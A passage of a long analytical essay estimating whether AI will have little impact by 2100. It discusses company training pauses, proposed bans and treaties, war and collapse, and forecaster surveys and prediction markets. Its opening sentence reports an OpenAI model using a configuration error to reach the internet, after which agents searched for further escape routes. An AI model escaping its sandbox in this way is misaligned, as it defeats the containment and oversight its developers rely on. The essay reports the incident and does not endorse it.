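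In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of agents look for other ways out and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

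Anthropic's next delay was longer, and the company says no incident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay will last at least six weeks, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. UNN also reports that Amodei himself recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

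Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November while holding back the next one. These are fair complaints about Anthropic's claim to be cautious, but whether the six-week delay was real hardly matters for AI's impact by 2100.

The companies don't want to stop either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI should improve more slowly but that "Progress will still seem fast". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks developers can make it safe. He also runs a company that sells AI. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier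 Essay* that the worry about authoritarian states seems to be about a pause by America or Anthropic alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. But the limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, so they would slow AI down without permanently capping it.

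Appeals and agreements have had no legal force. *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, was an open letter, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to Anthropic's decision to give independent evaluators access like that of an employee. Evaluators may make a company more careful, but they don't stop it from building better models.

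The bills in Congress would go much further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a House bill that would pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The bill would also ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or that could wipe out or disempower humanity. Some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

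This bill and its Senate counterpart are still in committee. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the bills' chances. But the Trump administration opposes mandatory licensing of new models, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. An American law also wouldn't bind developers in China.

### A limit that lasts until 2100

A long delay would reduce AI's impact by 2100 but not eliminate it. In the earlier growth example, AI added one percentage point a year to growth from 2026, which made output 109% higher by 2100 than it would have been without AI. If a ban postponed the start by ten years, output would still be 89% higher, and with a 50-year delay it would be 27% higher.

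Keeping AI's effect small would take a ban that nearly every country able to build AI joined and that later governments kept. If such a ban began in 2035 and had a 10% chance of breaking down in each decade, it would have about a 50% chance of surviving until 2100. A 30% chance of breaking down in each decade would lower that to about 10%.

Falling costs would make a ban harder to enforce over time. If computing continued to get 30% cheaper each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $800,000 after 20 years, even if nobody found a better method. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of universities, businesses and criminal groups instead of a handful of companies. A treaty could slow this by also restricting chip production, but that would mean restricting much of the computer industry.

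Some bans have lasted. Dozens of countries have banned human cloning for more than twenty years, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. But few people wanted human clones, whereas a country that secretly broke a ban on AI could gain money and military power.

The scope of the ban also matters. A halt to new training would have much the same effect as a technical stall, because existing models would stay in use. The pause in the House bill seems to work this way, since it would forbid people to train or modify covered systems or deploy unreleased ones. The bill's permanent ban might also cover AI already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, such AI has the traits they want to prohibit. If courts agreed, companies might have to withdraw products that people rely on.

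A ban may also come too late to keep AI's impact small. Governments have little reason to ban AI that disappoints, and Aaronson and Barak say that regulation isn't very important in AI-Fizzle. The pressure for a ban will probably be greatest when AI is already replacing many workers or causing disasters. By then AI may have reached level 8, and a ban can't undo a level already reached.

### War and collapse

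War could stop AI more abruptly than a treaty could. Chipmaking depends on a few factories and on suppliers in many countries, and a major war could destroy enough of them to halt production for years.

A war would keep AI's effect small only if it came before AI crossed the threshold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a war that severe is 0.5% a year. Over the 74 years to 2100 the chance is about 31%, but if AI would otherwise reach level 8 within 20 years, only the roughly 10% chance of war in those years counts. The world would also have to fail to recover. West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output by the mid-1950s, about ten years after the Second World War. A nuclear war could do far more damage, but survivors would still have books, computers and probably copies of the models.

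A trader on Manifold asked whether a world war that ended the pursuit of superintelligence would count as AI-Fizzle, but didn't say why the war began. If two countries fought over territory and AI had nothing to do with it, AI's effect would stop at whatever level it had reached. A level of 7.5 would count as little effect under the middle threshold. Another comment on the market calls this kind of outcome "a very technical form of AI fizzle".

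A nuclear war would count as an effect of AI if a country started it because it feared that a rival was about to build superintelligence. If the war killed hundreds of millions of people, it would be one of the most important events in history, and AI would have helped to cause it. This holds even if the superintelligence was never close to working, because people's responses to a technology are part of its effect. The Manifold trader who expected such a war called AI-Fizzle underrated, but a war with this cause would make AI's impact enormous.

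Many wars have several causes, so AI might be responsible for only part of a war's effect. If the effect were at level 9.5 and AI accounted for a tenth of it, AI's share would be at level 8.5, above the middle threshold but below the high one. If AI accounted for a hundredth, its share would be at level 7.5. Historians would argue about which fraction was right, as they still argue about the causes of the First World War.

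The same distinction applies to a collapse. If a natural pandemic or a huge volcanic eruption destroyed industrial civilisation in 2035, AI would have had little effect, judged by the middle threshold, provided it hadn't already reached level 8. But if someone used AI to engineer the pandemic, AI's effect would be vast.

A natural collapse would make the prediction of little impact come true without showing that AI was a weak technology. A new medicine would have little effect if its only factory burned down, but that wouldn't mean the medicine didn't work. Someone who predicted little impact because language models are unreliable would have been right by luck.

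### What each threshold would require

Bans, war or collapse are very unlikely to keep AI's impact below the low threshold, level 7, because AI has probably passed it already. If it hasn't, governments or a catastrophe would have to stop it within the next few years and take existing systems out of use nearly everywhere. The nuclear example suggests that even decades of public hostility don't remove a technology that completely.

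On the middle threshold, a ban would have to begin before AI reached level 8 and last until 2100, and existing systems would have to stay below that level on their own or be restricted too. If there is a 20% chance that an effective worldwide ban begins in time, a 30% chance that it then lasts, and a 50% chance that the AI it leaves in use stays below level 8, the chance of all three is 3%. A 10% chance of a sufficiently destructive war or collapse before AI reaches level 8, with a 30% chance that recovery takes the rest of the century, would add another 3%.

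The 10% combined chance that the earlier illustration gave restrictions and war therefore looks somewhat too high. Reducing it to 6% lowers the overall chance of little impact, by the middle threshold, from about 19% to about 16%. These inputs are guesses, and anyone who thinks a lasting worldwide ban is likely would need a much higher figure for restrictions and war.

Politics could matter most at the high threshold. Existing AI is very unlikely to reach level 9, so a lasting halt to better models would be enough to keep AI below it, even if people kept the systems they have. There is also more time for a war to interrupt progress. If AI needed 50 years to reach level 9, the same 0.5% annual risk would add up to about 22%.

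But a ban on superintelligence alone might not be enough. AI that only matched people in most fields could still do most of the world's work, and it could copy itself far faster than people can train new workers. To keep AI below level 9, governments would probably have to set the limit well below human ability and hold it there until 2100.

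## What forecasters say about 2040, 2050 and 2100

The 16% chance that AI stays below level 8 until 2100 came from invented inputs. Many people have published forecasts on similar questions, and much of their apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts concern different outcomes and dates. For example, traders on one market gave AI a 6% chance of fizzling, while a group of superforecasters gave a 97% chance that the world economy would never grow by more than 15% in a year this century.

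### AI's impact by 2040

LEAP's question is the closest to the right one because it uses Silver's scale. In April and May 2026, its experts gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of being at level 8 by the end of 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That leaves 30% for everything below level 8. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%, which leaves 34.5% for the lower levels.

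Both groups had expected less in the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that survey puts the experts' average chance of level 8 or higher at 63%, leaving 37% for lower levels. They gave 15% to level 6 or lower, a range that includes the VCR, and so 22% to level 7. The American public gave level 8 or higher only a 43% chance, leaving 57% for lower levels. Both groups answered the same question about the same date, so the 20-point gap is a real disagreement.

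Among people who took part in both surveys, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25, so members of the public probably still give AI less than an even chance of reaching level 8 by 2040. The averages for experts and superforecasters rose only slightly, but about 15% of people in these two groups raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

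The 2026 averages also give a rough idea of how the experts divided their 30%. If p₅ is the probability of level 5, and so on, the average level is

8 + p₉ + 2p₁₀ − p₇ − 2p₆ − 3p₅.

Setting this equal to 8.06, with p₅, p₆ and p₇ adding up to 0.30, gives p₆ + 2p₅ = 0.10. The chance of level 6 or lower is then between 5% and 10%, down from 15% nine months earlier. This range is approximate because the 8.06 comes from people who answered both surveys, while the probabilities come from the whole panel. If the whole panel's average were 8.01, the range would be 7.5% to 15%.

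Even 5% may look high to someone who thinks AI has already passed level 7. According to Murphy and colleagues, many panellists with high forecasts argued in 2025 that it had, and a few thought the richest societies had already reached level 8. Those with low forecasts often put existing AI at 5 or 6 and saw it as an extension of the internet. The experts' disagreement about the low threshold was therefore partly about what level AI had already reached. Anyone who believes AI has reached level 7 should give no probability to a lower level in 2040, so the 15% must have come from the other experts. If half the experts gave 0%, for example, the other half gave 30% on average.

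### From 2040 to 2100

LEAP's question about impact stops at 2040, but the answers limit what the same people can consistently believe about 2100. If a level still counts as reached when AI's impact later falls, AI can stay below level 8 until 2100 only if it stays below level 8 until 2040. Each panellist's probability for 2100 therefore can't be higher than their probability for 2040. The same is true of the averages, so the experts' figure for 2100 can't be more than 30%. This limit wouldn't apply if "impact by 2100" meant the difference AI makes in that year, because a war or a ban could then reverse what AI had done by 2040.

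The figure should be below 30%, but how far below depends on why the panellists doubted that AI would reach level 8. One low forecaster quoted by Murphy and colleagues pointed out that computers took about 25 years to have their effect, and that the internet took 15 years to produce the web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. A 30-year delay after the release of ChatGPT would last until 2052, which is a good reason to expect less effect by 2040 but hardly a reason to expect little by 2100. The same is true of the shortages of chips, energy and factories that many of the low forecasters mentioned, because the sixty years from 2040 to 2100 are long enough to build more.

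Some of their other reasons would last longer. One panellist asked what AI would give the average citizen beyond better games, cheaper goods and a robot to clean the house. If AI has few uses that people care about, more time won't help much. (A robot that really cleaned the house might matter about as much as the washing machine did, though.)

Suppose two thirds of the experts' 30% reflects doubts about speed, and AI in those cases has a 90% chance of reaching level 8 later in the century. Suppose the other third reflects doubts about whether AI is useful at all, and the chance in those cases is only 30%. The chance that AI is still below level 8 in 2100 would then be 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.70, or 9%. Getting from 30% to the earlier 16% requires a slightly better than even chance that AI, having missed level 8 in 2040, stays below it for another sixty years. That seems too pessimistic about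 AI if most of the experts' doubts concern speed, but about right if many of them think the technology itself is weak.

### Bets on a fizzle

Metaculus users gave AI-Fizzle an 11.8% chance in July 2025, when 230 people had answered the question. An older copy of the question, from when 195 people had answered, shows 29.5%.

The 35 newcomers couldn't have caused such a fall by themselves. If they had all answered 0% and the first 195 people had kept their forecasts, a simple average would still have been 25%. Either many of the earlier forecasters changed their minds, or the site's formula, which gives recent forecasts more weight, had stopped giving the old ones much.

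The probability that AI-Fizzle lost went mainly to the most extreme worlds. The combined probability of Singularia and Paperclipalypse, the two worlds with superhuman AI, rose from 20.5% to 36.5%. AI-Dystopia gained 5.5 points, while Futurama, in which AI matters about as much as the industrial revolution and people remain in charge, lost nearly four.

Traders on Manifold gave AI-Fizzle a 10% chance in December 2025, and traders in a nearly identical Manifold market gave it 6% in May 2025. Both markets run to 2150. Their probabilities were much closer for a fizzle than for human extinction, which stood at 7% in one and 30% in the other. One trader noted that the markets were duplicates and that someone could make money from the difference in 120 years.

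Another trader gave a reason not to go much lower than this. He conceded that twenty-five years is a long time for AI to do very little, but thought 1.2% was far too low because a forecaster's whole picture of the world can be wrong. Technologies have arrived decades late before. This argument is strong for 2050 but weaker for 2150, when a two-decade delay would make no difference.

### Human-level AI and fast growth

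Other forecasts are closer to the high threshold, since they concern AI that could do most human work or transform the economy. In the 2026 survey, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, as did superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person.

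If AGI arrives, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% chance that AGI arrives by 2100 gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Yet the same experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by the end of 2040. Part of the difference may be that the 35% is an average and the other figures are medians, but many experts apparently think AI could matter as much as agriculture without being AGI in this demanding sense. The 20% chance of no AGI by 2100 therefore can't be treated as the chance that AI stays below level 9. AI could also stay below level 9 after AGI arrived, if society was slow to use it.

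In an earlier tournament, the same people's forecasts varied widely depending on which outcome they were asked about. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran for four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for good explanations. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster gave a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave only a 2.75% chance that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in at least one year up to 2100.

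Superforecasters can look like believers in AI or sceptics, depending on whether one quotes the 75% or the 2.75%. The two answers are consistent if superforecasters expected capable AI to change the economy slowly. But their answers weren't perfectly consistent, because in a survey after the tournament they gave a 3.8% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 and only 3% by 2100. A single forecaster couldn't coherently give both answers, since any such growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100.

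The same follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that changed the world just as profoundly. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070. During the tournament, they had given Bostrom's announcement a 20.5% chance by 2050. They also expected a less demanding kind of "advanced AI" by 2060, which would have to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly. These forecasts are too different to summarise as a single date for "human-level AI".

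Superforecasters' estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 rose only from 75% in 2022 to 80% in 2026, but their estimate for mid-century rose much more. In 2022 they gave about a 20% chance by 2050. In 2026 their median date, assuming AGI happens at all, was 2047, which implies at least a 40% chance by then. The two surveys used different definitions and different people, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the progress between them changed superforecasters' minds mostly about when AGI will come rather than whether it will.

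Two older forecasts for 2100 give different probabilities for the same outcome because they use different evidence. In 2021 Tom Davidson estimated a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. Karnofsky, who summarised that work, put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two thirds.

Davidson deliberately ignored almost everything about AI except how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they hadn't succeeded. His method extends an old puzzle about how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is how often it has risen before. In a simple version, suppose the first year of trying has a 1 in k chance of success. After n years of failure, the chance of failing for another m years is

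(k − 1 + n)/(k − 1 + n + m).

If researchers started in 1956, by 2021 they had been failing for 65 years and had 79 years left before 2100. Setting k at 2, the traditional choice, gives a 54% chance of success by 2100. Setting it at 300 gives 18%, close to Davidson's figure. The result therefore depends mostly on how hard one assumes the problem was at the start. Davidson also used versions based on the number of researchers and the amount of computing, but none of them could account for what the AI systems of 2026 can do. His 20% is a reasonable starting estimate, but it needs to be updated with evidence from actual AI systems.

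In 2023, one forecaster gave a 73% chance that the world in 2100 would look broadly as similar to 2023 as 2023 did to 1946, with no economic growth above 30% a year and no existential disaster. This leaves room for AI to change a lot, since people got computers, the internet, jet travel and the contraceptive pill between 1946 and 2023. AI at level 8 would fit easily within that amount of change.

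### Economists on growth

Economists expect modest growth even if AI improves quickly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast American economic growth first without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and writes novels good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize.

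Economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress. The median economist expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or by 3.5% if AI progress had been rapid. The median AI expert expected 3.0% and 5.3%, and the median superforecaster 2.5% and 4.0%. All of these medians are far below growth of 15% or 30% a year.

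The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth could include a significant effect from AI, even though it is close to the current rate, because government agencies and private forecasters typically expect long-run growth of only 1.7%. If growth stayed 0.8 points above that from 2026 until 2050, output in 2050 would be about 21% higher than at 1.7% growth. If AI were responsible for half of the difference, it would add roughly 10% to output, about as much as the productivity boom that computers and the internet helped bring after 1995. On economic grounds alone, that would put AI near level 8 by mid-century.

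In the rapid-progress scenario, the economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. It would be hard to describe a society that changed this much as little affected, although growth of 3.5% wouldn't be unprecedented.

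### The forecasts compared

The table gives each forecast as the chance that AI falls short of the outcome in question, except for the economists' forecast, which is a growth rate. In several rows, the chance is 100% minus the published figure.

| Who answered, and when | Question | End date | Nearest threshold | Chance of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Will AI's net impact on society reach level 8? | End of 2040 | Middle | 30% |
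| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | End of 2040 | Middle | 34.5% |
| American public in LEAP, summer 2025 | Same | End of 2040 | Middle | 57% |
| Metaculus users, July 2025 | Which of the five AI worlds will come to pass? | 1 January 2050 | Middle, roughly | 11.8% |
| Manifold traders, December 2025 | Same | 2150 | Middle, roughly | 10% |
| Manifold traders, May 2025 | Which AI future will we get? | 2150 | Middle, roughly | 6% |
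| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Will AI's net impact on society reach level 9? | End of 2040 | High | 65% |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Will most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists? | Before 2100 | High | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Will Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI exists? | 2100 | High | 25% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Will world output in any year beat its previous record by more than 15%? | 2100 | High | 97% |
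| Tournament experts, 2022 | Same | 2100 | High | 81% |
| Davidson, 2021 | Will anyone develop AGI? | 2100 | High | 80% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Will anyone develop transformative AI? | 2100 | High | About 33% |
| One forecaster, 2023 | Will 2100 differ from 2023 by more than 2023 differs from 1946? | 2100 | High | 73% |
| Economists, October 2025–February 2026 | How fast will the American economy grow? | 2045–2049 | None | 2.5% growth a year, or 3.5% after rapid AI progress |

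The figures for the high threshold range from 20% to 97%, but the people who gave the lowest and highest don't necessarily disagree. Superforecasters in 2022 gave both 25% and 97%, depending on whether the question was about AGI or growth. The 65% for level 9 will fall if the date moves from 2040 to 2100, but nobody asked the experts by how much.

None of these groups forecast the chance that AI stays below level 8 until 2100, but their answers put some limits on it. For LEAP's experts it can't exceed 30%. For Manifold's traders it should be at least 10%, because AI that stays below a level until 2150 must also have stayed below it until 2100. This treats AI-Fizzle as equivalent to staying below level 8, which is only roughly true. The limits also come from different groups, so they aren't the upper and lower bounds of one group's estimate.

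### What people still disagree about

Different dates may not fully explain why LEAP's experts gave 30% for 2040 and Metaculus users gave 11.8% for 2050. If both groups had the same expectations, AI that was still below level 8 in 2040 would have about a 60% chance of reaching it by 2050. That is possible, but it would be remarkably sudden after such a slow start. AI-Fizzle also covers some outcomes at level 8, so it should be more likely than staying below that level. Metaculus users therefore probably expect more from AI than LEAP's experts do, unless they put some disappointing futures under Futurama or AI-Dystopia because those labels fitted better.

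Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on AI's impact. On the LEAP question, the gap between their average levels for 2040 fell from 0.36 in 2025 to 0.17 in 2026. In the 2022 tournament, both groups answered the same question about fast growth, and experts gave it a median probability of 19%, compared with 2.75% for superforecasters. The two groups may still disagree about growth, because the LEAP question is about impact in general.

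The largest remaining disagreement seems to be about what society does with capable AI. Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in experts' long-range economic forecasts came from different views about the effects of AI progress rather than its pace. This contradicts an argument by Tom Cunningham, whom they cite, that people who disagree about AI and the economy mainly disagree about how capable AI will become.

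Individual economists were also uncertain. Assuming rapid AI progress, the typical economist thought there was a one in ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1% a year and a one in ten chance that it would be above 7%. Output doubles in about 70 years at 1% and in about ten years at 7%. These forecasts all assume the same very capable AI, so better predictions of AI's capabilities wouldn't be enough to settle how much it will change the economy.

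## How much weight such forecasts can bear

A published forecast can mislead even if everyone behind it answered honestly. The respondents may have answered a different question from the one in the headline, or they may have no skill at predicting events seventy years away. Such faults can make a small effect from AI look either more or less likely than it is.

### A vote share reported as a probability

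LEAP asked its experts what percentage of its panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress by then. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) reproduces the question. LEAP's first report presented the answers as probabilities that the experts hadn't given, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

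Bouchard draws a comparison with election forecasts, where a candidate's predicted share of the vote is different from their probability of winning. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote might mean a 70% or a 90% chance of winning.

A blogger called titotal showed how far a panellist's best survey answer can differ from the probability she gives an outcome. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%. That is her best answer if the survey penalises squared error, as LEAP does. If it penalised absolute error, her best answer would be 20%.

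A panel that chose at random would split evenly among the three scenarios, so mistakes by panellists tend to pull each share towards a third. Both 23% and 28% are below a third, which suggests that they are too high as probabilities. But nobody can work out the right figures, because some panellists probably answered the simpler question of what would happen, as at least one superforecaster said he had.

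The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report by early December 2025. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". A co-author defended the format by saying that the institute can score a prediction about votes in 2030, while people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but the institute could also have asked about probabilities. The question about Silver's scale does ask for probabilities, so this mistake doesn't affect the 30% chance that experts gave to AI being below level 8 in 2040.

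Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. None of the scenarios described stagnation. Reading only about impressive futures may have raised panellists' expectations and led them to rate a small effect as less likely than they otherwise would have. The report's author replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That scenario looks less ambitious now that OpenAI's agents finish about a third of eight-hour research tasks. The question about Silver's scale includes low levels, so it should raise panellists' expectations less.

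The wording of a question affects answers most when the probabilities are tiny. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median respondent gave human extinction by 2100 a 5% chance when answering in percentages. When the survey asked for odds of one in some number, and listed examples such as being struck by lightning, the median answer was one in 15 million. People answering in percentages rarely enter numbers as small as 0.00001, so small percentages in surveys are often too high. This matters more for the low threshold, where the estimates are only a few per cent, than for a figure of 30%.

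### What a bet on 2150 pays

Traders on Manifold have little reason to correct the price of an AI fizzle, even if they know it is wrong, because the market won't pay out until 2150. Someone certain that AI won't fizzle could buy "no" for about 90 units of play money and receive 100 at the end, a profit of 11% over 124 years, or less than 0.1% a year. At 2% interest, 90 units would grow to about 1,050 over the same period. The market's creator admits that the date is too distant for anyone betting for profit.

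The problem is worse for prices that are too high. Someone who thinks AI-Fizzle has a 30% chance can pay 10 units for a share worth 30 on average, a return of about 0.9% a year. That is poor, but roughly ten times what someone betting against a fizzle would earn. Small probabilities in very long markets therefore tend to be too high, which would exaggerate the chance of a fizzle.

The risk of extinction similarly raises the price of a bet on a fizzle, because nobody could collect winnings after extinction. Suppose a trader thinks a fizzle has a 10% chance and extinction 30%. If she considers only the 70% of outcomes in which she could collect, the chance of a fizzle is 10 in 70, so she would pay up to about 14% of the payout for a share in it.

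Traders don't have to wait until 2150, since they can sell to somebody else before then. When one person asked why anyone would bet "yes", another answered that the perceived probability might rise. But a price set this way depends on what traders expect other traders to believe.

The nearly identical market shows how little trading it takes to move such a price. AI-Fizzle stood at 20% when 51 people had traded and at 0.7% when 55 had, with only about 350 units of play money changing hands in between. Nothing in the news justified this nearly thirtyfold fall, and the price was back up to 6% after 69 people had traded. The market's creator calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use its probabilities as a guide when deciding which answer was correct, so a trader who moved the price at the end might also change the result.

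### How Metaculus combines its forecasts

The question about the five worlds is multiple choice, and Metaculus requires each person's answers to total 100%. The combined figures for July 2025 add up to 100.1% because of rounding. On some other Metaculus questions, people forecast each option separately, and the combined figures don't have to add up to 100%. If this question worked that way, the 11.8% for AI-Fizzle might be out of proportion to the rest.

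Metaculus takes a median of the forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It numbers them from oldest to newest and weights forecast n in proportion to e^√n. With 230 forecasts, the newest 35 carry about 72% of the weight, so a few dozen people largely determine the published figure. This could explain the fall from 29.5% to 11.8% even if few of the earlier forecasters changed their minds.

A median can also hide a minority who take an outcome seriously. On another Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, 44 forecasters had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%, because most thought the outcome was almost impossible but a minority thought it was likely. Opinions about a fizzle could be similarly lopsided. If five forecasters gave it 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 60%, for example, the median would be 10% and the mean about 23%.

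LEAP's figures for Silver's scale are means, while Metaculus's is a median. Part of the gap between the LEAP experts' 30% and Metaculus's 11.8% may therefore come from how the forecasts were combined, not from different beliefs. A median limits the effect of people who enter extreme numbers for fun, but it can also give too little weight to a serious minority. If a fifth of well-informed people expect a fizzle, a combined probability should reflect that, so the Metaculus figure is probably somewhat too low.

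### The record of long-range forecasts

Metaculus has a good record on questions that have already resolved. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* reports a score of 0.127 for the site's combined forecasts. It also finds that forecasts were less accurate on questions where people had revised their answers more, and forecasters have revised the chance of a fizzle a great deal.

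But the site opened only in 2015, so none of those questions ran for even half of the 26 years the five-worlds question will take. Superforecasters also earned their title on questions that mostly resolved within about a year. Much of the skill in answering such questions is remembering that most things don't change in a few months, so a president who is in office today will probably still be in office in June. Over 74 years, that habit could make superforecasters expect too little change and overestimate the chance of a small effect.

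Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters, reports that experts' accuracy in his earlier study declined towards chance about five years ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues checked predictions up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than other well-informed people at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. Some things are therefore predictable decades ahead, but it is hard to know whether AI's effect on society is one of them.

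Forecasters often expect too much of technology. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely before 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that expert judges considered fewer than half of them correct and on time. But about 80% of those in computing and communications were correct, so the overall record may understate how reliable forecasts about AI are.

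AI researchers have made some famous forecasting mistakes. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. This is a good reason to expect delays in AI's progress, but a delay of thirty years hardly matters for a question about 2100. Simon also wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They still couldn't sixty years later, and an error that large does matter for a forecast about 2100.

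In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser found very few collections of old forecasts that were precise enough to score and covered at least ten years. People mostly remember the funniest failures and luckiest successes among past predictions. The record therefore supports wide ranges, but gives only weak reason to move an estimate up or down.

### AI forecasts that have resolved

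Recent forecasts about AI's abilities have mostly been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the median LEAP expert, surveyed at the end of 2025, expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

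That result is less dramatic than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had each solved only one problem, but three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added only two to the combined total.

But other results also suggest that forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute found that both groups had also underestimated AI's scores on three well-known tests, including one of competition mathematics.

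One of LEAP's forecasts about mathematics can't be scored yet. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI companies have claimed solutions since then, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, hasn't accepted any.

Some forecasts have also overestimated AI. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but in late 2026 AI agents still fail at many fairly short tasks that a skilled person can do. Companies have overestimated how soon AI would reduce their staff. About twice as many of McKinsey's survey respondents expected cuts in 2025 as later reported them.

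The forecasts that proved too low were about what AI can do, while the staffing forecast, which proved too high, was about the effects of using it. LEAP's question about Silver's scale is also about effects. The benchmark results therefore justify lowering the chance of a small effect, but by much less than if the question were about test scores.

The institute hopes to identify the most accurate forecasters and see what else they believe. This would be of limited help, because Murphy and colleagues found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if everyone adopted the views of the panel's best forecaster, they would probably still be very unsure about 2040.

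### Whether this century is likely to be exceptional

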